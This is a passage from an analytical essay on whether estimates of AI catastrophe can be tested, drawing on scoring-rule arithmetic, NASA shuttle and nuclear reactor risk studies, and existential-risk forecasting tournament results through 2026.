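
Under the logarithmic rule it is roughly:

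∫₀^ε p [ln(p/ε)]² dp = ε²/4

For a 95% chance that F is ahead after N questions, F's expected lead has to be 1.645 standard deviations above zero, assuming that the total follows a normal distribution. That requires:

N ≈ 1.645² × (average of D²) / (average of D)²

This comes to about 81,000 questions (1.645² × 3/ε²) under the Brier rule and about 108,000 (1.645² × 4/ε²) under the logarithmic rule. Both numbers fall by a factor of 100 if the organiser asks only questions with true probabilities below 1%.

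| Set-up | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions, Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate | 1 trillion | 100 million |
| Different questions, with the constants kept | 1.9 trillion | 2.1 billion |
| Same questions, all probabilities | 81,000 | 108,000 |
| Same questions, only true probabilities below 1% | 810 | 1,080 |

The normal approximation is rough here because the average probability in the last row is 0.5%. Only about four or five events would happen, and the result depends heavily on which ones. The true requirement is probably somewhat higher, but still far below a trillion, and Narayanan and Kapoor go too far in calling systematic overestimation of tail risks "simply empirically undetectable". A tournament organiser could find the useful questions without knowing the true probabilities, by picking those to which G assigns exactly 1%.

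The disagreement between A and B would take even fewer questions to settle. If A gave 1% to each of 300 independent events and those figures were right, there would be only a 5% chance that none of the events happened. Someone who had given each event one in a million would have expected none to happen.

Methods for scoring forecasts of unlikely events do not make p(doom) scorable. An organiser could ask forecasters about 800 unlikely events, such as coups in stable democracies or explosions at particular factories, and learn who exaggerates risks of that kind. Learning the same about AI catastrophe would require similar questions, and nobody has hundreds of independent cases in which a new kind of intelligence might have taken over but did not. Many p(doom) figures also aren't small. If the true probability is 20%, better methods for scoring tail risks would not help, because the problem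 is that the event can happen only once.

### Do scoring rules push estimates up?

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that scoring encourages high estimates. The logarithmic rule penalizes a forecaster infinitely for giving 0% to something that happens, but only slightly for giving 1% to something that never does. They conclude that a forecaster with only a range in mind should report its higher end.

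The Brier and logarithmic rules are both proper, meaning that a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting her honest probability. If she is unsure of the probability, her best report is the mean of the values she considers possible, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Suppose she thinks there is a nine-in-ten chance that the risk is 0.1% and a one-in-ten chance that it is 20%. Her mean is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20%, or 2.09%.

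| What she reports | Expected Brier score (lower is better) | Expected logarithmic score (closer to zero is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, her median | 0.0209 | −0.145 |
| 2.09%, her mean | 0.0205 | −0.102 |
| 20%, the high end | 0.0525 | −0.252 |

Reporting the high end gives her the worst expected score under both rules. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote that a proper rule rewards the mean, but add that the median might be closer to what we intuitively call her true belief. In this example the mean is about 21 times the median. But the mean, 2.09%, is the chance of catastrophe that follows from her own beliefs, so reporting it does not exaggerate the risk. It is also the figure she would need to decide how much to pay for protection.

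The infinite penalty gives her as much reason to avoid saying exactly 100% as exactly 0%. If she has any doubt, her mean is already between the two.

For extinction, the incentive is the opposite, because a forecaster who cares only about scores she will be alive to receive should report a probability of zero. Most people who state a p(doom) in an interview face no scoring rule, so neither incentive explains their figures.

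Narayanan and Kapoor have a better argument that estimates are biased upward, based on selection. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. If a group of election forecasters all favoured incumbents, a few elections would reveal the bias. There is no similar check on a group that overstates or understates the risk from AI.

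### The Space Shuttle

Some catastrophe estimates have been tested, because people took the same risk many times and survivors could count the results. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the report on the 1986 loss of the shuttle Challenger, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100. Feynman noted that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

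Some data supported the engineers' figure. A safety officer had studied the history of solid-fuel rockets, the type used as the shuttle's boosters, and found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for a mature design. He thought special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000, and each shuttle had two boosters, which roughly doubled the risk. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no crew, and that with people on board the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman couldn't tell whether they meant the probability was close to 1 or should be.

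The managers had access to higher estimates of failure. Jones's paper from NASA's Ames Research Center, *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, describes an early study that found a failure rate of about 1 in 40 for such boosters. NASA replaced this with an "engineering judgment" of 1 in 1,000 or even 1 in 10,000. Its Johnson Space Center later put the chance of a booster failure, the kind that destroyed Challenger, at 1 in 100,000.

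Before the Challenger accident, the shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss. That record had a 79% chance of happening if the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 was right, and a chance of almost 100% if the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 was right, so it favoured the managers by about 1.3 to 1. After Challenger broke up on the 25th flight, the record favoured the engineers by nearly 800 to 1. By the time the programme ended in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights. Two or more losses had a 39% chance at the engineers' estimate and about a one-in-a-million chance at the managers'.

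The engineers could see that something was wrong before a shuttle was lost. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the booster joints. In one case the erosion went a third of the way to the depth at which a ring had failed in a test, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the rings were not designed to erode at all. If a crack runs a third of the way through a beam in a new bridge, the design has failed, even if the bridge still stands. He compared relying on past flights to playing Russian roulette and being reassured by surviving the first shot. The erosion was better evidence about the risk than the number of safe landings.

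Two losses are enough to rule out a risk of 1 in 100,000 but not to confirm 1 in 100, because they fit any constant rate between roughly 1 in 20 and 1 in 500. The risk also changed over time. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, used NASA's later risk model to reconstruct it and found little improvement over the first 25 flights, because the main dangers had not been addressed. The large improvements came after the losses of Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia exposed those dangers. NASA cut the risk by almost a factor of ten overall. If it ended up near 1 in 100, the early flights must have been nearer 1 in 10, and the engineers had been too optimistic as well.

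NASA had also received an estimate that looked much too gloomy. Jones reports that an analysis during the Apollo programme gave less than a 5% chance of success. NASA's administrator feared that such numbers "could do irreparable harm" and stopped the work. Apollo then reached the Moon without losing anyone in space. Jones thinks the fear of failure made everybody work harder, and that abandoning the analysis let NASA later build a dangerous shuttle. That is plausible, but if an alarming estimate leads people to remove the danger, their success cannot show whether the estimate was right.

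### The Reactor Safety Study

Nuclear engineers faced a problem closer to that of AI forecasters, since they had to estimate the chance of an accident that had not yet happened. In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission relied on a poll of experts to estimate that the chance of the worst reactor accident was around one in a million for each year a reactor ran. It also admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*.

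The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) estimated the probability of a serious reactor accident by calculation. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed the work, which took 60 people three years. The team drew event trees, which start with a failure such as a broken pipe and follow what happens as each safety system works or doesn't. They also drew fault trees, which start with the failure of a whole system and trace it back to pumps, valves and operators' mistakes. There were no records of such an accident, but there were records of the parts failing, so the team could combine the parts' failure probabilities.

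The 1975 Reactor Safety Study estimated the chance of a core melting at one in 20,000 per reactor per year, or one in 200 per year for 100 reactors. Its executive summary put the chance that those 100 reactors would cause an accident killing 1,000 or more people at one in a million per year, the same as for a meteor striking a US population centre. The study said its accident probabilities could be off by a factor of five in either direction. American commercial reactors of this type had then run for only about 200 reactor-years without a core melting, which would have been unsurprising even if the true rate were one in 200 per reactor per year.

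After critics attacked the calculations, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission appointed a review panel under the physicist Harold Lewis. The panel couldn't tell whether the study's estimate of one in 20,000 was too low or too high (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978, *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*). The study had probably underestimated failures with a common cause, but it had also left out operators' ability to improvise during an accident. The panel was sure only that the study's error bounds were "greatly understated". In response, the commission withdrew any past endorsement of the executive summary.

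Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, illustrates common-cause failure with Japan's Fukushima plant, which had 13 backup diesel generators. If each had an independent one-in-ten chance of failing in a given year, the chance that exactly 12 would fail in the same year was about one in 100 billion. In 2011 a single tsunami disabled 12 of them. Carlsmith's conditional probabilities avoid the mistake of assuming independence in principle, but he had no failure records for any of his steps.

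The first test of the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) came in March 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its coolant after about 400 reactor-years of commercial operation in the US. The study's estimate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years implied a 2% chance of at least one by then. *Evaluation of the Three Mile Island accident in the context of WASH-1400*, a Los Alamos laboratory analysis, found the accident consistent with the study's probabilities, but it assessed the chance of the small release of radioactivity that had occurred, not the chance of a melted core.

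Defenders of the nuclear industry made stronger claims. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which drew on work by the electricity companies' research institute, argued that the study's figures were probably too pessimistic, and at the very most too optimistic by a factor of less than 4. *WASH-1400* (1981), a paper in the journal Nuclear Technology, argued from operating experience that the core-melt probability could not be an underestimate. Engineers examining the damaged reactor did not learn until later in the 1980s that about half its core had melted. Even when many people survive an accident and can investigate it, they can take years to establish what happened.

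The later worldwide record looks worse for the study. Raju counted core damage at eight commercial reactors in 15,247 reactor-years through 2012. *How safe is nuclear power?* (Rose and Sweeting, 2016) used other accident lists to estimate a rate for core melts.

| Count | Estimated rate per reactor-year | Compared with the 1975 figure |
|---|---|---|
| Raju, counting Fukushima's three damaged reactors separately | 1 in 1,906 | 10.5 times as high |
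| Raju, counting Fukushima once | 1 in 2,541 | 7.9 times as high |
| Rose and Sweeting | 1 in 3,704 | 5.4 times as high |

Raju prefers to count the three reactors separately because each contributes its own years of operation, which makes sense for estimating a rate. But the same tsunami caused all three failures, so counting them once is safer when asking whether the accidents could be bad luck. At a rate of one accident per 20,000 reactor-years, we would expect 0.76 accidents in that time, and the chance of six or more is about one in 7,000. At one per 4,000, the top of the study's range, that chance is 19%.

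This test is also somewhat unfair, because the study covered American water-cooled reactors, while Raju's list includes Chernobyl and two accidents at gas-cooled French reactors. In the United States, Three Mile Island was the only core melt at a large commercial plant in roughly 4,000 reactor-years. Even if the 1975 figure was right, the chance of at least one by then was about 18%. So after half a century, the figure may be several times too low or about right for the reactors it described. Rose and Sweeting also had to rely on lists from a newspaper and an academic, because the International Atomic Energy Agency publishes no list of nuclear accidents.

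The list of failure paths proved useful much sooner. The Reactor Safety Study had found that small coolant leaks and human error contributed heavily to the risk of a core melting. In September 1978 Lewis and colleagues complained that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's research and regulation did not adequately reflect this finding. Six months later a small leak and operators' mistakes led to the accident at Three Mile Island. The commission's historian, Thomas Wellock, writes in its short history, also titled *The Reactor Safety Study*, that the accident "destroyed a reactor, but it saved a report". Investigators called for more risk analysis, and by 1982 the commission was using it to license reactors and choose what to inspect.

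Numbers still played a part in this success. The analysts needed rough probabilities of pump failure, valve failure and human error to know that small leaks deserved more attention than the dramatic pipe breaks people tended to imagine. A comparison between two accident paths can hold even when errors make the total unreliable, especially if the same error affects both paths. Lewis and colleagues recommended using the method in much this way. Where data were poor, analysts could still map the possible accidents and say what they didn't know, without pressure to quantify what they couldn't.

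A list of possible accidents can also leave out an important one. The executive summary of the Reactor Safety Study said the team was unlikely to have overlooked an accident that would significantly change the overall risk. Lewis and colleagues replied that no such list can be complete, and they were not convinced that fires and earthquakes contributed as little to the risk as the study had concluded. At Fukushima, an earthquake cut off the plant's outside power, and the tsunami that followed flooded its generators.

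## Whether accuracy on other questions vouches for a catastrophe estimate

Nobody can score a forecaster on AI catastrophe, but forecasters do have records on elections, wars and the test scores of new AI systems. If accuracy on those questions implied accuracy about catastrophe, a listener could adopt the p(doom) of whoever had the best record. This would work only if accurate forecasters roughly agreed about the risk and if skill at forecasting the next year or two extended to the rest of the century.

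### Who has a record

Most of the people who gave the well-known estimates have no scored record, though a few websites now track public figures' predictions about AI. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) links news stories to claims such as Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would soon write 90% of code and Jensen Huang's that it would pass every test by 2029. The AI Prophecy Index (2025) tracks 22 forecasts each by the researchers Carl Shulman and Leopold Aschenbrenner, and 12 by Ajeya Cotra. These lists can show whether a dated claim came true, but nobody can calculate a Brier score for a claim without a probability.

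Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano once gave probabilities for the same event, an AI reaching gold-medal standard by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. Christiano gave it 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025, which favoured Yudkowsky by about 2 to 1, although both men had thought it unlikely. Longterm Wiki's *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, a machine-written page, also lists some of his early failed predictions, including a technological singularity by 2021. One bet and a few old failed predictions are not enough evidence to judge how well calibrated he is.

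The superforecasters have the best-documented records, which come from the Good Judgment Project, Philip Tetlock's team in a tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran in the early 2010s. The questions included conflict in the East China Sea and changes of leader in Russia and Zimbabwe. According to *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), the team's best method of combining forecasts was on the right side of 50% for 86.2% of daily forecasts, and beat the average of a control group by 60%. Most of the questions closed within two years, though, and being on the right side of 50% doesn't show that someone can tell a risk of 0.1% from one of 3%.

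Other forecasters with strong records give much higher figures for AI. Eli Lifland, a top competitive forecaster, put the risk at 35% in a 2022 review of a book by the philosopher William MacAskill, who had put it at 3%. The wiki page *Eli Lifland* collects remarks on this disagreement by the blogger Scott Alexander, who calls Lifland a star forecaster. Later lists report Lifland's estimate as 35–40%. Some other members of his forecasting group, Samotsvety, which has won several competitions, are almost as worried. The figures below come from people or groups with scored records, but they refer to different events.

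| Forecasters | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | AI causes extinction or leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | by 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| The same superforecasters | AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years | by 2100 | 2.13% (median) |
| Users of Metaculus, a forecasting site | an AI failure kills more than a tenth of humanity | by 2100 | 3.99% |
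| Six members of Samotsvety | AI causes more than a million deaths in one year | ten years from 2024 | 9.7% (range 1–40%) |
| Thirteen members of the same group | AI takes over, if no other catastrophe comes first | by 2100 | 25% |
| Eli Lifland | AI takes over | this century | 35% |

Differences between the events explain part of this spread, since a million deaths would be only about one person in 8,000, but they can't easily explain all of it. Lifland's 35% and the superforecasters' 2.13% could both be right only if about 94% of AI takeovers left at least nine-tenths of humanity alive, and people who fear a takeover rarely expect so many to survive.

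Although the six Samotsvety members answered the same question, their answers ranged from 1% to 40%. The forecaster at 40% put the chance of superintelligence within ten years at 40%, and the chance of a million deaths in a year at 70% if it came and 20% if it didn't (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.40). That forecaster counted deaths in wars fought with AI, which another member was unsure whether to include. One experienced member wrote of swinging "between 0.2% and 20%", a hundredfold range.

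### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest comparison of proven forecasters with specialists is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 people forecast dangers from AI, nuclear war, disease and other sources. About half were superforecasters and the rest were specialists in these subjects. They first forecast alone, then discussed their forecasts within their own group, then joined mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. They could revise their forecasts at each stage.

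The organisers paid participants for accuracy on questions that would be settled within a few years. They could not do this for questions about 2050 or 2100, so they asked participants to predict what the other superforecasters and experts would say and rewarded those who came closest, a method called reciprocal scoring. They also gave prizes for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Participants therefore had more reason to think hard than someone asked unexpectedly on a podcast.

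Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians:

| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction or leaves fewer than 5,000 people | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

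Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that superforecasters put the probability of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 1%, and experts put it at 6%. People sometimes confuse these figures with the ones for AI. Ezra Karger himself, speaking from memory to Rodriguez and Harris, gave them as the two groups' estimates of extinction caused by AI.

The medians also hide disagreement within each group. In the first stage, the superforecasters' estimates for AI extinction by 2030 ranged from zero to 21.9%. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* counts between five and eight superforecasters who answered exactly zero, depending on the extinction question. An answer of zero implies complete certainty, which is odd for people who specialise in careful probabilities, though some of them may only have been rounding. A low estimate did not mean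 indifference, since both groups gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks.

Participants had four months of discussion and were offered money for persuading others, but few changed their minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when the result is unlikely to embarrass them. Consistent with this, participants who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They also overestimated how worried the other participants were.

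Participants who commented on the institute's announcement gave more ordinary reasons. One remembered waiting over a week for replies and working with about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another had never seen people change their minds in an online comment thread. Experts dropped out at a rate of 51%, compared with 19% for superforecasters. More conversation might not have helped much, though. A smaller project in 2023 gave both sides far more time to argue, and they still ended about 20 percentage points apart.

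The experts were also an unusual group, so their 3% should not be read as the view of AI researchers in general. About 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about AI is common. A commenter added that specialists who volunteer to spend months debating the end of the world may be more open than their colleagues to strange ideas.

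Reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting others' answers, seemed at first to favour the lower estimates. The best-scoring fifth of superforecasters gave a median of 0.088% for AI extinction by 2100, and the best-scoring fifth of AI experts gave 0.24%, though that was only five people. But Hadshar points out that superforecasters did better than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and that the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small community who often discuss forecasts with one another, so they may have won prizes partly because they knew one another's views.

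### How accurate the participants were

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute reported the results that September and summarised them in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Superforecasters and experts scored about equally. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to rule out chance. Superforecasters and experts both did much better than a sample of the educated public.

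The groups tied overall but differed clearly on AI. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the progress that AI systems later made on three standard tests and at the olympiad.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
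| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Each of the four results favours the experts by between 2 and 4 to 1. The results are far from independent, because the rapid improvement of large language models lay behind all of them, and anyone who underestimated it was likely to miss all four. Multiplying the ratios would give odds of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, but this is valid only for independent results. The combined evidence is probably much closer in weight to a single result than to 65 to 1. The experts also underestimated AI's progress.

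The superforecasters were more accurate than the experts on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines captured about 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 320,000 and the median expert 600,000. The experts expected faster change in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate than the superforecasters only on AI. This looks more like a difference in general outlook than in skill.

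Individual participants also failed to beat the very simple rules of predicting no change and extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was still no evidence that the median beat extending the trend. These rules are little help with a question about an unprecedented catastrophe. Predicting no change means predicting no catastrophe, which is correct every year until one happens.

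The institute then checked whether more accurate participants held different views about long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. (A correlation of 1 or −1 would mean that accuracy predicted opinion perfectly, and 0 would mean that it didn't help predict it.) So the accuracy scores are no good reason to prefer either the superforecasters' 0.38% or the experts' 3%.

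A null result of this kind has limits, which a rough calculation can show. Even if the institute could score all 169 people, a measured correlation of zero would be compatible with a true one of up to about 0.15 in either direction. Luck weakens the test further, because 38 questions are too few to separate skilled forecasters cleanly from fortunate ones. Suppose that lasting skill accounts for 30% of the variation in scores and luck for the rest. The correlation between skill and opinion could then be as high as:

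0.15 / √0.30 ≈ 0.27

That would still be a weak relationship, with skill accounting for about 7.5% of the variation in opinions about risk. The study makes it unlikely that good forecasters as a group are much more or much less worried than bad ones, though they could be slightly more or less worried.

A correlation of zero between accuracy and worry also cannot show that short-range skill is useless for judging catastrophe. Suppose the true risk lies near the middle of the participants' estimates. Skilled forecasters' estimates would then cluster around it, while some unskilled forecasters would guess too high and others too low. The correlation would be zero even though skill carried over perfectly. To detect this, the institute would have to check whether the accurate forecasters agreed with one another more closely than the others did.

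### Other subjects and longer periods

Some forecasting skill carries over between subjects. Few superforecasters specialized in hydrogen or bioweapons, yet they matched the experts on questions from the experts' own fields. Much of this skill probably comes from good habits, such as checking how often similar things have happened and changing one's mind in small steps.

AI seems harder to forecast than most subjects. An analysis for Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, found that forecasts about AI on the forecasting site Metaculus were better than chance but worse than the site's average. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks (the standard tests of AI systems) and overestimated other measures, such as growth in computing power.

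A group that has forecast AI well can also get it wrong later. In 2016, 352 AI researchers estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones. In 2023, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged that on the whole they had got the pace "just right". But in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers, the median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. AI did so in 2026. Both surveys asked AI researchers about AI, though the respondents were not all the same people.

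Evidence about longer periods is thin and somewhat confusing. niplav, a blogger who analysed forecasts on Metaculus and the site PredictionBook, found that people were generally less accurate when they forecast a long time before the answer was known. However, questions that stayed open longer received slightly more accurate forecasts. Those questions may be easier, for instance because they more often ask about unlikely events. The correlations were tiny, from −0.05 to 0.02, and niplav couldn't use them to estimate how far ahead forecasts become useless.

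Tetlock and several colleagues tested forecasts from 1988 and 1997, in which specialists and generalists had estimated the chances of political changes over the following 5, 10 and 25 years. The specialists were better at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting changes to national borders. Long-range skill is therefore possible, at least for slow-moving matters with plenty of history. AI catastrophe is a much less favourable case. In a 2022 proposal, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Tetlock and others accepted that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit such questions badly, because feedback comes too slowly and good short-range proxies are hard to find.

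### The record to late 2026

Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has regularly surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its founding report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), describes a panel of 339 experts, including computer scientists and economists. Some of LEAP's early questions now have answers.

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts, including his own, with what had happened by October. Todd writes about AI and its risks, and had joined the panel in August 2025.

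| Measure | Other forecasters | Todd | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | mostly below Todd | 32% by end of 2026 | about 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, hard programming problems | well below Todd on average | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | most said 3 hours by end of 2026 | 6 hours by end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
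| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | most said 4% by end of 2025 | range included the result | 5.7% |
| Annual rate of revenue at leading AI companies | superforecasters said $90 billion by end of 2026 | $225 billion by end of 2026 | over $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and that AI researchers had also underestimated it, but by less. The heads of AI companies were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly. By his account, what they said would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months. He also rated *AI 2027* highly, a scenario of very rapid progress that Lifland co-wrote in 2025. Events had moved 70–90% as fast as it described.

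This is useful evidence, but it falls short of a scored record. Todd chose the comparisons and graded himself. The executives mostly gave dates without probabilities, so nobody can check whether they were calibrated. All of these forecasts also cover a single period in which progress sped up, and someone who always expects rapid change will look accurate in such a period.

Forecasters also did considerably better when they looked only a year ahead. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports on a survey in which people predicted the best benchmark scores at the end of 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. For simple computer tasks they predicted 60%, and the result was 72.6%. Their largest benchmark error was 20 percentage points, on a test of hacking skill. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress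 in 2026*, the same forecasters underestimated the companies' revenue and overestimated how much the public would care about AI, so forecasters don't always underestimate AI. People who had recent results could extend a trend for a year. Todd thinks he went wrong because in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether a recent acceleration would last, and he often forecast something in between.

Mathematics produced the largest surprise. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. These are famous problems that each carry a $1 million prize. Todd gave 7% by the end of 2027. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) is stricter, requiring an AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof. Its 17 forecasters gave a median date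 of December 2035. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Two months later, a mathematician at Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, working with the company's Claude model.

Some of those low forecasts were less mistaken than they look. Several LEAP panellists pointed out that the prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award, which they thought made the 2027 and 2030 dates almost impossible whatever AI could do. Others misjudged the technology, arguing that the existing kind of AI could not produce the new concepts such problems demand, or that only one of the seven problems had been solved in 25 years. The result also doesn't help in choosing between groups, because experts, superforecasters and the public had all given similar answers.

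### Did the sceptics lose credit?

People who worry about AI can argue that these misses discredit the low estimates of catastrophe. The superforecasters gave the lowest figures for both AI progress and extinction from AI, and they were wrong about progress. The two beliefs were also connected, since someone who expects no powerful AI for decades has an obvious reason to expect no catastrophe from it. In a survey after the XPT, the median superforecaster gave only a 13% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070, defined as AI that could cheaply replace all human labour or transform the world as profoundly.

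The same survey lets us estimate how much that reason mattered, because it asked participants to suppose that AGI did arrive by 2070. Hadshar reports the medians:

| Probability of extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| From AI, by 2100, with no assumption about AGI | 0.225% | 2% |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

If we treat the superforecasters' medians as one person's beliefs, which is only an approximation, the risk without AGI by 2070 (call it r) follows from:

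0.225% = 0.13 × 1% + 0.87 × r

This gives r ≈ 0.11%. If this person now reads the news from 2026 and raises the chance of AGI by 2070 from 13% to 90%, their estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100 becomes 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 0.11%, or about 0.9%. That is four times their old estimate, but less than half of what the experts said before making any such assumption. If AGI came as early as 2030, it would have 70 years to cause harm before 2100, so a figure between the 1% and 3% in the table might be fairer.

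So by their own reasoning, superforecasters who underestimated progress should now be several times as worried. Many have begun to adjust. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* reports that in spring 2026, LEAP's superforecasters and experts both expected AI to affect society more than they had nine months earlier. But even if superforecasters accept that AGI is coming soon, most of the gap between their catastrophe estimates and the experts' remains, at least for this century.

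The remaining disagreement is about what advanced AI would do, and the resolved questions barely address it. A person could have predicted every benchmark score and still believed that engineers would keep such systems under control. In the XPT, the participants most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-range indicators, so the results could not have been much evidence of which side was right. Forecasters have also predicted AI's effects better than its abilities in one respect. Most of them, including Todd, correctly expected little visible change in GDP or employment by 2026.

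Fast progress bears mainly on the first premise of Joe Carlsmith's six-step estimate, that powerful AI becomes possible and affordable to build. Even certainty about that premise raises his total only to 7.9%. To reach Lifland's 35%, someone would also have to change their mind about how hard it is to make AI safe or to stop it once it misbehaves, and a mathematics score is poor evidence about either question.

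The institute hopes to learn more by finding the LEAP panellists who prove most accurate on AI questions and looking at their other beliefs. This would test people on AI itself, though more on its abilities than its dangers. The next large set of XPT questions closes in 2030. One asks whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his early warnings about superintelligence, will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1 on the speed of AI, but the two groups could still disagree about whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

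## Substitutes for a record

Since nobody can have a record on AI catastrophe, researchers look for other evidence that could bear on an estimate. They can score forecasts of smaller disasters, or agree in advance which early events should change a forecaster's mind. They can also reward forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts, or ask AI systems that do well on ordinary forecasting questions.

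### Smaller harms

In LEAP's ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, respondents estimated the probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Assuming that such an event happens, experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that it comes by 2035 and a 25% chance that it comes by 2031. Multiplying these by the experts' 62% gives about 31% by 2035 and 16% by 2031, so some of the panel's forecasts could start to look accurate or inaccurate fairly soon.

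The same panel estimated the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. Panellists answered for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

| Median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
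|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

By 2030 people should know roughly which scenario came true. If an expert who gave these answers sees rapid progress, her estimate for 2050 should be about 5%, and if it isn't, colleagues can ask why. This tests whether she is consistent, but she could still be wrong about both scenarios.

The 50-death question will do little to settle whether superforecasters or experts are right about extinction. Superforecasters were far less worried about extinction than experts in the 2022 tournament, but in 2026 they gave the smaller disaster a higher probability, 70% to the experts' 62%. The result will favour the superforecasters by only 1.13 to 1 (70 ÷ 62) if the disaster happens by 2050, and the experts by 1.27 to 1 (38 ÷ 30) if it doesn't.

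A tenth of humanity is also about 16 million times as many people as 50. To get from one to the other, a forecaster has to assume something about how quickly disasters become rarer as they get larger. Suppose that deaths in AI disasters follow a power law, as deaths in wars roughly do. Among disasters that kill at least 50 people, the share that kill at least k times as many is then:

k^(−α)

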